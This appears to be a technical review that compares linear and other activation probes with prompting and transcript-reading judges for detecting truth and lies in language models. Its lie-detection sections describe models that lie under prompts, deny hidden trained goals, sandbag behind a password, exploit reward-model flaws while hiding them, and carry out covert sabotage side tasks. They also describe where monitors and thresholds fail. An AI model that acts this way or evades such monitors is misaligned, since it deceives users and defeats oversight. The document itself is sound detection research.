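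Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic probe on the original model's activations and applied it to the fine-tuned model's without refitting. Its cross-task accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2%. Fine-tuning apparently strengthened a direction that was already present, which is some evidence that it draws out knowledge the model already had.

### When the wording looks unfamiliar

A new topic is only one way for test data to differ. Haller and colleagues kept the facts and changed the text, so that it looked less like what the models had seen in training. They used five kinds of change:

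- one to five random typing errors
- a stray punctuation mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters
- inverted word order, in the style of the film character Yoda
- negation, which also reverses the label
- machine translation into French or Spanish

They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)]

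Perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of 0.25, and 20 if every token has a probability of 0.05. For OLMo, a model whose training data is public, average perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often the statements' word sequences occur in that data, so perplexity is a reasonable but rough measure of familiarity.

The study covered ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo and OLMo 2 families. The datasets were True-False (simple statements on six topics), OpenBookQA (science questions), TruthfulQA and 11 subjects from MMLU. For each model, dataset and method, Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to the AUROCs on the original and altered versions:

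AUROC ≈ a + β × average perplexity

A more negative slope β means a faster decline. These are some of the slopes:

| Model and dataset | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Six-shot P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, True-False | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| OLMo 2 13B, True-False | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
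| Llama 3.1 70B, True-False | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | −2.14 | −2.22 | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | −3.35 | −5.30 | −0.92 |

The paper's main text swaps the two probe values in the first row. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't be below −1. It is safest to compare the three methods within a row and ignore the absolute values.

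The more robust method differed between models. On True-False, P(True) declined about 1.4 times as fast as the linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B, though that difference is not much larger than the uncertainty (the standard errors are 0.08 and 0.09). For the 70B model, the linear probe declined 2.6 times as fast as P(True), and P(True) was also more robust on the other three datasets. This reversal matters because the 70B model, for which asking was more robust, is the closest of the ten to current large models.

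A probe can have a flat slope because it already scores at chance on the original statements, so its score has little room to fall when they change. For Gemma 3 4B, the linear probe's slope was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets. Real scores vary at least a little between versions of a dataset, so this probe probably never rose above chance.

The design also favours the probes. Haller and colleagues refitted each probe on the altered statements and tested it on other statements with the same alteration, because they wanted to know whether true and false remain separable inside the model. Each probe could therefore adapt to an alteration, such as misspelling, from labelled examples. In practice, a researcher would fit a probe on clean statements, apply it to whatever text arrives, and probably see its performance decline faster.

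Refitting can make a large difference when statements are negated. On Llama 3.1 8B, negation did not affect either type of refitted probe, while P(True) declined. Poulis and colleagues did not refit their city probes for negation, and the scores were reversed at some layers. Only the refitted probes could use the information, although it was available in both cases.

Gaps in the model's knowledge don't explain the decline. On MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in an ordinary test, P(True) and the non-linear probe declined at least as fast as on the full set. Unusually, translation reduced the non-linear probe's AUROC without making the text noticeably less probable.

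### Statements that need computation

The statements discussed so far required the model only to recall a fact. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require it to work something out from simple facts, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. The model has to know where each city is and then count the ones in Germany.

Probes on lists of two cities had AUROCs near 1.0, but a model can judge some of those statements by comparing two facts. With three cities, the AUROC dropped to roughly 0.8, and longer lists reduced it only a little more, so the difficulty seems to come from having to count. A probe fitted on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted on five-city lists. The model's activations on five-city lists therefore contained some information about truth, but in a direction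 that the two-city probe did not find.

Arithmetic gave a similar pattern. Probes worked well on single operations such as "37 + 15 = 52", but a probe fitted on statements with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on statements with three, such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13". Probes reached their limits at similar levels of difficulty in all four models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters. Harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that length may contribute to the weaker results.

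These failures don't show that prompting would do better, because the study did not analyse the models' answers. A small model might also fail to count the cities when asked, as both methods failed on Villuri and colleagues' longer grid walks. But a prompted model can write out intermediate results before it answers, while a probe on the bare statement can use only what the model computes in a single pass. For multi-step statements, a fair set of baselines should include a prompt that lets the model write out its steps.

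### Giving the probe the same question

A prompt states the task, but a model given a bare statement may only be predicting how the text continues. If prompting beats a probe that reads activations from the bare statement on a new topic, the reason may be that the model was asked a question, and its output may have no advantage over its activations.

Poulis and colleagues ran several controls to find out what about a question changes a probe's direction. They put the statement between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:", and read the activation at the end. Differently worded questions gave similar directions, and replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. When they removed "Answer:" and kept the question, the directions stayed close to those for bare statements, so the question alone is not enough to change them much. "Answer:" probably matters because the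 model has to give its verdict immediately afterwards, so the activation there has to contain that verdict.

Replacing the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright." also changed the probe directions, but less than a question did, and transfer between tasks stayed much as it was for bare statements. A question mainly improved transfer from counting statements to simple facts in the Gemma models, rather than from arithmetic as in the Llama models. Using a question also requires refitting the probe with the question in place, because probes fitted on bare statements often did much worse on activations that followed a question.

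Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, provide the prompted baseline that Poulis and colleagues lack. They trained on one of the six True-False topics and tested on the other five, using LLaMA2-7B-chat and the activation at the last token of the last layer. Their question was whether the statement "accurately reflect[s] the truth". The average accuracies were:

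| Method | Accuracy on new topics |
|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe, bare statement | 55.7% |
| Model's "Yes" or "No" after a question | 61.7% |
| Mass-mean probe, statement with the question | 75.2% |

On new topics, the probe does 6.0 points worse than asking the model when the question is left out, and 13.5 points better when it is included. A study that compared only the first two rows would find probes worse than prompting, and one that compared only the last two would find them better.

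The question works by making the directions that separate true from false statements more alike across topics. For bare statements, the true-false difference directions for cities and inventions had a cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A similar question raised it to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues used labels from all six topics to choose the question's wording. This small leak from the test data can't explain the gain, because the worst of the ten wordings they tried still gave 69.3%. The question helped less with changes in grammar. When they trained the mass-mean probe on affirmative statements, its accuracy on negated ones was only 55.5% with the question and 49.5% without it.

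A last-layer probe reads the vector from which the model computes its answer, so the probe's lead over "Yes" and "No" comes from a better direction, a better cut-off or both. Zhang and colleagues take this lead as a sign that the activations contain information about truth that the model's responses do not show, but the comparison doesn't support this.

The choice of threshold could account for much of the margin, as it did for Villuri and colleagues' small model. Zhang and colleagues labelled a statement true whenever "Yes" was more probable than "No", without correcting for any bias in the model toward one of the words. A matched test would set the threshold on the training topic and apply it unchanged to the others, as is done with the probe's weights. Moving the probe to the middle layer, where it could use information that is lost in later layers, raised its accuracy only from 75.2%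 to 79.2%.

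## Detecting lies: probes against questioning the model

Probes should be much better at detecting lies than ordinary mistakes. When a model makes an ordinary mistake, its activations may be as wrong as its output. If it has learned that Chicago is in Canada, a probe has no better answer to find. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. If a model knows where Chicago is and still says Canada, its activations may separate the true answer from the false one.

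However, they may not do so at the moment of the lie. Wang and colleagues also count a false statement as a lie if the model generally knows better but has become confused, and the activations may then contain no sign that the statement is false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a stricter definition, which requires the model to know in that same context that it is lying.

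Lie detectors also differ in what they detect. Unlike a truth probe, a deception probe learns from honest and deceptive replies, which often differ only in whether the researchers told the model to deceive. Suppose a user asks for a wrong answer about the capital of France and the model says "Toronto". The statement is false, and Wang and colleagues count it as a lie, but the model probably isn't trying to mislead anyone. Conversely, a truth probe should accept a misleading answer if every statement in it is true. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect a third category, statements that the model believes to be false, which can be true if the model is wrong.

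### Three baselines

| Baseline | What it uses | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | The reply, taken at face value | On every lie that is false |
| A later question to the same model | The reply and the model's own knowledge | When the model maintains the lie |
| Another model that reads the transcript | The reply, and sometimes the written reasoning before it | When the text contains no sign of the lie and the reader doesn't know the facts |

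Outperforming the model's own statements on a set of lies is very weak evidence for a probe, because the researchers chose those statements for being false. The informative comparisons are with the model's answer to a later question and with a transcript reader's judgment.

After a suspected lie, a researcher can continue the conversation with "Did you lie?", or quote the conversation in a new prompt and ask whether it contains falsehoods. The score can be a number that the model writes or the difference between its log probabilities for "Yes" and "No". One weakness of direct questions is that models frequently double down on their lies, as *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) found. Its method is to ask the model unrelated yes/no questions after the suspected lie and fit a logistic regression to the answers. This baseline uses labels, as a probe does, but no activations.

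### Models that give wrong answers on a cue

In an early test, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models with up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 datasets. The training answers were correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error if it contained Bob. For sums, Bob accepts a result only if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one, so he calls "37 + 15 = 62" true.

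The researchers fitted linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The correct answer and the model's answer are the same on Alice's prompts, so a probe could learn to follow either, but they differ on Bob's. On Bob's prompts, probes from the middle layers mostly still followed the correct answer, while probes from later layers sometimes followed the model's answer.

Mallen and colleagues, like Garg, express a probe's AUROC as a share of the range between a floor and a ceiling. Their ceiling comes from a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts, and their floor from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method, a logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between the two contexts. In a harder test, the researchers fitted it on Alice's easiest questions and applied it to Bob's hardest ones. Its average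 AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and it recovered 75% of the gap. The share varied widely between tasks and was 92% for one about hemispheres but only 40% for SciQ.

The output baseline fails here because training made the model give Bob's answers. Its low score doesn't measure how well a more suitable question would have worked, such as the same question with Alice's name in the prompt instead of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues note that the model's output has a similar ceiling to the probe's, so asking with Alice's name would give an AUROC of about 0.87, better than the transferred probe's 0.79. An overseer who doesn't know that the name is the cue couldn't do this. The experiment shows that a probe can work when the output is wrong and the cue is unknown, but it doesn't compare the probe with asking the model about its answer afterwards.

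### Asking the model to judge its own reply

Wang and colleagues used a later question of this kind as their baseline for lie detection. They tested it in five settings in which a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, lies:

| Setting | Why the model lies | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Instructions give it a role, such as campaign worker, that creates pressure to lie | It answers truthfully without the pressure |
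| Harm Pressure | The user says that they want the answer in order to cause harm | It is right at least 75% of the time when the question is neutral |
| Password Lock | Fine-tuning taught it to imitate a weaker model on maths problems unless the prompt contains a password | It is right at least 75% of the time with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Fine-tuning taught it to obey an encrypted instruction and deny knowing of it | It obeys new instructions in the same code |
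| Auditing game | Fine-tuning taught it to exploit flaws in the model that scores its replies, and to hide this goal | Some unusual prompts make it reveal the goal |

MASK and Harm Pressure use the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7. Password Lock and Secret Side Constraint use fine-tuned versions of it, and the auditing game uses a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers allowed training on unrelated data but no labelled examples from any of the five settings, because in practice nobody would have labels for the lies that matter most.

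For the main baseline, they quoted the transcript in a new prompt, asked the model that had produced it whether it contained a factual error, and had the model write a score. The average AUROC was 0.82, and it was 0.95 on MASK, which they included as an easy case. Adding many solved examples left the average at 0.82. Steering, which adds a supposed honesty direction to the activations while the model judges the transcript, reduced it to 0.54.

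The best method was to fine-tune the model to be honest before using it as the judge. Wang and colleagues generated about 10,000 sets of instructions that told Claude to deceive users, then trained the model to confess to having such instructions or to having lied earlier in the conversation. When the tuned model judged with a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode, the average AUROC rose to 0.88. The training data contained no examples from the five settings, so the model could not have learned the relevant facts from it.

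There is no probe average to compare with 0.82 or 0.88. Wang and colleagues tried probes on Claude Haiku 3.5, got poor results on MASK and the auditing game, and dropped the technique before testing it on all five settings. The figures they give come mostly from a transfer test in which the probe learned from replies to instructions to be honest or dishonest and then judged lies told in role-play:

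- Averaging the probe's scores over the whole reply gave an AUROC of 0.696 in the configuration closest to an earlier study of Llama, which had reported 0.964.
- Training and testing on only the last token of the reply raised the best AUROC to 0.816.
- Adding a question about whether the last reply was false, and reading the activation at the answer, brought no overall improvement.

Wang and colleagues call this truth probing, but the labels in their main training set distinguish honest from dishonest instructions. The probe is therefore closer to a deception probe, so its weak transfer is limited evidence about probes trained on true and false statements.

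They state several caveats. Some of the lie labels may be wrong, especially in the auditing game, where it is unclear how much the model knows about its own goal. Techniques that failed might work with more development, and probes have been useful in audits that looked for properties other than honesty. They also found that the best detector in Harm Pressure was one feature of Haiku's activations, associated with correct multiple-choice answers, which separated lies from truths perfectly. The activations therefore did contain the information, but finding it took a detector suited to that type of question.

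The 0.82 also has a weakness as a baseline, because the models were trained to lie but not to defend their lies when asked about them in a different context. Asking would be much less effective against a model that lied consistently in every context, and Wang and colleagues made little attempt to build one.

The same baseline also works on lies that researchers did not set out to create. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models' training leads them to make false claims about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. When asked to classify their own replies, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false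 data had similar accuracy.

These were truth probes in the sense used here, and they performed about as well as asking the model. Their advantage was that they needed less compute, because a probe can reuse activations the model already computes, while asking requires another run.

### Letting another model read the transcript

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published the best-known comparison of a probe with a transcript reader in 2025. Its researchers fitted the probe, a logistic regression, on activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct under contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested it on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of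 deceptive replies.

As a baseline, the researchers gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and asked whether Llama had been deceptive. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe, even though the researchers had put more effort into improving the probe. One critic argued that people hoped probes would reveal information that the text doesn't show, and that a tie means probes aren't doing this. The critic conceded that a probe might detect such information and still only tie because of other weaknesses.

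A tie on these transcripts is inconclusive. If a reader can identify nearly all the deceptive replies from the text, a probe has almost no room to do better, whatever it detects. The probe also seems to respond partly to deception as a topic, because it sometimes gave high scores to honest confessions of an earlier deception.

Part of the headline result depended on how the threshold was set. Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary replies, although the method classifies each reply by its average score. When they set it from these averages instead, the share of lies caught in the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. This correction doesn't change the AUROCs.

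Cooney and colleagues then ran the comparison on about 30 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Their test, Varied Deception, uses trivia questions that each model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They asked each question again, once with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and once with one of 64 that induce a lie. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

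They compared four detectors:

- a probe that follows Apollo Research's method and reads the reply
- a probe that reads the activation where the model answers "Did you lie in the last message?"
- a logistic regression on the model's yes/no log probabilities for 50 unrelated questions
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the reply and any written reasoning, but not the instructions to lie

The researchers could choose a small neural network instead of a linear classifier for either probe. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies accepted, for which guessing gives 0.5. These are some of the results:

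| Model | Apollo-style probe | "Did you lie?" probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The judge beat the Apollo-style probe on every model except Llama 3.3 70B, two Gemma 3 models and Gemma 2 9B, none of which write out their reasoning before answering. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, can probably identify their wrong trivia answers, but without the reasoning it has little basis for telling a lie from a mistake. It also had a fixed, untuned threshold, which counted a reply as a lie only when the judge rated it "definitely lying". For models that write out their reasoning, the judge usually scored above 0.9. These models were not instructed to hide their lies in that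 reasoning, so the result may not hold for a model that tries to hide them.

The comparison also gives the probes an advantage. The model had the instruction to lie in its context when it computed its activations, but the researchers removed that instruction from the judge's transcript. A probe might therefore detect the instruction instead of the lie.

For the unrelated questions, Cooney and colleagues also replaced the log probabilities with activations from the same answers, and the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76. This is one of the few comparisons in which both methods used the same labels, questions and replies. But the activation version used a single fixed layer and a different type of classifier, so a better choice of either might have closed the gap.

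In the larger comparison, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability. Wang and colleagues' poor results on Claude Haiku 3.5 had raised the possibility that these probes stop working on more capable models, but the larger comparison suggests they don't.

The most favourable recent results for probes come from tests on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". On SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, the strongest probe had an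 AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest model that read the transcript. On BashArena, the probe had 0.980 and the model 0.976.

These leads are small, but AUROC can hide differences at the strict thresholds that a monitoring system needs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in side-task runs than a transcript-reading Kimi K3. The transcript readers saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its instructions, so the test doesn't show whether the probe would beat a monitor that reads both. Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning out because future models may not reason in readable text. They also argue that a probe's low cost is itself an advantage, so a probe that only ties with a transcript reader is more useful as a monitor than as evidence of hidden information.

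Much of this success came from probes more complex than simple linear ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four types of probe on about 153,000 transcripts, and only one type averages ordinary linear probes over several layers. When Kimi K3 was the agent in SHADE-Arena, this linear type had an AUROC of 0.89, while two more complex types that read many tokens and layers reached 0.98. On the largest Qwen and Nemotron models, the AUROCs of all four types were within 0.05 of each other.

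### Lies that depend on the model's training

Prompted lies have an instruction that a detector can pick up. Cooney and colleagues therefore also trained 13 models to behave in a hidden way and deny it. One of them assumes that the user is a woman and uses the matching French grammar when it translates, but says that it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only the lies for which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. The median results were much lower than on prompted lies:

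| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It led partly because the researchers chose the lies using the written reasoning, which the judge then read. The Apollo-style probe still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often (AUROC 0.75), so its fall to 0.52 is partly due to the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary chat replies.

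They also produced the gender lies with instructions instead of training. The Apollo-style probe still scored 0.5, so the missing instruction can't be the only reason for its failure. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 with instructions, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. Fine-tuning may have made the lie harder to detect, or the probe may have relied partly on the instruction.

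Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains both prompted and trained lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on its transcripts and describes some of the types of lies. In one, a model falsely tells a user with a harmful aim that it doesn't know the answer. In another, it contradicts its established description of itself. According to Cooney and colleagues, Apollo-style probes and unrelated questions both performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

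Some of that failure may come from incorrect labels. In one setting, an automated check of the Llama 3.3 70B transcripts disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If every disagreement meant the label was wrong, even a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only (0.66 + 0.87) / 2, or about 0.77.

Llama also answers questions about its own goals unreliably. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it had never learned, it falsely confessed to them 17.5% to 20% of the time. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. If a probe beats direct questions on Llama, the reason may therefore be that the baseline is unusually weak.

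Hollinsworth and colleagues tested lie detection on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a different hidden goal, most of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. They asked each version about the goal it had and about goals it didn't have, and removed the reasoning. The same denial could be a lie from one version and the truth from another, so someone who read only the denials couldn't tell which were true. A complex probe usually could, with a median AUROC of 0.908.

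But the model's own output did just as well. After the denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the log probability of "Yes" from that of "No". This method needs no training data and had a median AUROC of 0.913. The probabilities behind the model's follow-up answer thus revealed that its written answer was a lie. They also revealed when a hint had made models abandon an exam answer they had given in all ten neutral runs. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the probe and the follow-up question were both close to perfect. The probe did better on the smallest Qwen model and on two of the Nemotron models. Villuri and colleagues had also found that a probe's advantage over the raw output scores shrank in a larger model.

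The results on hidden goals look much better than Cooney and colleagues' results on similar models. Better probes may not fully explain the difference, since the untrained follow-up score was also high. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's reasoning and honest denials that the monitor had not flagged. This filtering and the choice of question may both have helped.

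The probe's performance depended heavily on context for one of the eight versions, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to steer business customers, but not free users, towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. For business customers, the probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.997. When a free user asked the same model about the same goal, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that, in conversations with free users, the model may not believe it has the goal. If so, the denial is not a lie in that context, and an auditor who asks only as a free user would learn nothing about the goal, even from a probe that works correctly.

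## What a margin shows about hidden knowledge

When a probe beats every output method in a comparison, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows something it does not express. That conclusion depends on three premises:

- The probe does better than the tested output methods at the same task.
- No untested output method would do as well as the probe.
- The probe did not learn the answers from its labels or from the wording of the items.

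If all three hold, the probe must be getting information from the model's computation that is missing from the output. That information might still be about the model's uncertainty rather than the fact itself.

Researchers can compare a probe only with output methods that someone has thought of, so the claim that no output method would do as well is always provisional. On Villuri and colleagues' logic task, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time when it had to reply at once, while a probe labelled 89.8% of the conclusions correctly. With up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning, the model's own accuracy rose to 90.2%. Reasoning adds computation, so this doesn't show that the immediate output already contained the answer. But the model could express the answer, and researchers who tested only immediate replies might have called it hidden.

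### Rival explanations

Five other explanations predict a margin even if the model hides nothing:

| Explanation | What one would see if it is right | What one would see if knowledge is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompt | Another prompt, or room to reason, brings the output up to the probe's score | The probe leads under every reasonable prompt |
| Badly set threshold | The output score ranks items as well as the probe does, and a new cut-off closes the gap in accuracy | The probe also ranks items better |
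| Knowledge supplied by labels | The lead disappears on facts absent from the training data, or when an output method gets the same labels | The lead survives both changes |
| Surface wording | A text-only classifier matches the probe, or the lead disappears on items with matched wording | The probe still leads on matched items |
| Detection of uncertainty | The probe predicts which questions the model gets wrong but can't pick out the right answer | The probe ranks right answers above wrong ones to the same question, and does so better than the output |

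A poor prompt and a bad threshold both produce wrong replies, but they need different fixes. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy depended mainly on how far the output scores lay from the threshold (rank correlation −0.93), while the ranking changed much less. For Qwen3-0.6B, a threshold that called half of the conclusions valid worked as well as one fitted with labels.

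The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's output score had an AUROC of 0.03, so it almost always ranked conclusions that don't follow above those that do. Moving the threshold can't correct that, but a different prompt can. Letters don't always cause this problem. Haller and colleagues also used "A" and "B" for P(True), with six solved examples, and P(True) worked well on their simple statements.

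Labels can supply knowledge directly if the training and test items share facts. A probe trained on the label for "The city of Chicago is in Canada" has an unfair advantage on "Chicago is a Canadian city". Without such overlap, the probe can still learn from the labels which features of the activations to use. Researchers can offset this by using the same labels to fine-tune the model or to fit a classifier to several of its output scores.

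To separate wording from judgement, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input and refitted the probe. Its AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, which means that much of the original score came from the conclusion alone. Many of the invalid conclusions were negated sentences, and the probe could detect those without the premises (AUROC 0.933). When the valid and invalid conclusions used the same words in different roles, the probe scored only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The result on these items is much better evidence that the model had computed whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

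A probe that detects only the model's uncertainty can also have a high AUROC. Gekhman and colleagues note that knowing an answer is wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one, so they compared answers to the same question.

Such a comparison helps only if the reported score uses it. *LUMOS* fits its probe on one correct and one incorrect answer per question, but its measure of "knowledge retention" averages the probe's scores for only the correct answers. If correct answers averaged 0.80 and incorrect ones 0.78, the measure would be 0.80 even though the probe barely separated them.

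### A 15-point margin with controls added

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and half of its answers are correct. A probe judges 85% of the answers correctly. When researchers show the model each answer and ask whether it is correct, the model is right 70% of the time. They then add one control after another (all numbers in this example are invented):

| Control added | Probe | Best output method | Margin in points |
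|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 70% | 15 |
| Better prompt, chosen on other questions | 85% | 74% | 11 |
| Cut-off set on other questions | 85% | 78% | 7 |
| No shared facts, and the same labels for both methods | 84% | 80% | 4 |
| All answers rewritten in one style | 83% | 80% | 3 |
| One right and one wrong answer to each question | 79% | 77% | 2 |

The last control uses 500 questions with two answers each. A method that detects only whether the model is unsure about a question would give both answers the same verdict, and so would be right half the time. Both methods lose accuracy on this control because some of their earlier success came from recognising difficult questions.

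The remaining 2 points could be chance. Suppose that only the probe is right on 70 of the 1,000 answers and only the output method is right on 50. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the margin is about

√(70 + 50) / 1,000 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

The 95% interval then runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points. The original 15-point margin would easily have passed a significance test, but that would have shown only that the probe beat a weak baseline.

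The size of each drop depends on the order of the controls. A better prompt can also correct the threshold, as solved examples did for Qwen3-0.6B, and a new threshold then adds little. The table therefore can't show how much of the original margin each explanation accounts for on its own.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

A margin can also come from giving the probe an easier task. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, report "a full 40% difference" between probe accuracy and generation accuracy for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. Their best probe on a single attention head is 83.3% accurate. None of their main output figures for the unmodified model gives a difference of 40 points:

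| Output measure | Score | Probe minus output, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful written answers | 31.6% | 51.7 |
| Score for both truthfulness and informativeness | 30.5% | 52.8 |
| Truthful written answers, few-shot | 49.5% | 33.8 |
| Multiple choice, by answer likelihood | 25.7% | 57.6 |

The subtraction compares different tasks, whichever figure one uses. The probe reads a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is true. The dataset has an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so always choosing "false" would be right about 56% of the time. When generating, the model must produce an answer itself, token by token, and an early token can commit it to a misconception.

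Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is much easier than factoring 8,633. A model that can only check the factors does not have hidden knowledge of them. With facts, the difference may come from a failure of recall, which Gekhman and colleagues compare to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

The multiple-choice test is closer to the probe's task because the model also gets the candidate answers. The model has to rank a true answer above about four false ones, so guessing would succeed roughly 20% of the time. This added difficulty explains little of the gap. If the probe's scores for true and false answers were normally distributed with the same spread, a probe with 83.3% accuracy would pick the true answer out of five about 77% of the time.

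A larger problem is probably that the model's choice depends on answer likelihood, which can favour a popular misconception. The probe also learned from labels. Li and colleagues describe randomly splitting 5,918 question-answer pairs, so the training data could include other answers to the held-out questions. They also chose the best attention head by its accuracy on the held-out pairs, which slightly favours the probe.

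A matched test would keep whole questions out of the probe's training data and ask the model whether each of the same answers is true. The probe might still lead, but its margin can't be calculated from the 40% figure.

### When the margin is zero or negative

A margin of zero may mean that the output already expresses everything the probe can read, or that neither method finds anything. Either way, the model may still have hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues point out that the number of possible internal scores is vast, so a single probe can show that information exists but can't show that it's absent.

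A margin may be negative because the probe is at the wrong layer. In Qwen3-0.6B, Villuri and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and about 0.95 from layer 16 onward. The model's YES–NO score difference had an AUROC of 0.887, so the margin is about −0.29 for a probe at layer 4 and about +0.06 for one at layer 16.

A linear probe may also be too simple. Suppose that two features of the activations can each be +1 or −1, and that a statement is true when they match:

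| First feature | Second feature | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | True |
| −1 | −1 | True |
| +1 | −1 | False |
| −1 | +1 | False |

If the four cases are equally common, the average activation is the same for true and false statements, so a mass-mean probe has no direction to use. Logistic regression also does no better than guessing. Multiplying the two features separates the statements perfectly. A more flexible probe could learn this product, but it could also learn more from the labels and the wording, so controls for those matter more.

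Too little training data can have the same effect, because many directions fit a small set of labels and most of them have little to do with truth. The amount of data needed varies. Li and colleagues needed as few as 40 samples to find a direction that made answers more truthful.

If the model answers every training question truthfully, a probe may also learn to predict the model's answer instead of the truth, as some late-layer probes did in Mallen and colleagues' experiment. When the model lies, such a probe agrees with the output even if the activations still contain the correct answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this "perfect aliasing". It studies probes at the position where the model predicts its answer and does not claim that the same problem explains failures elsewhere. It also notes that when Mallen and colleagues trained probes on correct labels in untruthful contexts,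 the probes recovered the truth nearly as well as in truthful contexts.

A failed probe is more informative if the same procedure works on a model that researchers trained to conceal a known fact. It also helps to test every layer and check that adding labels no longer improves the score. These checks make it less likely that the probe missed something, though they can't rule out an encoding that no tested probe can read.

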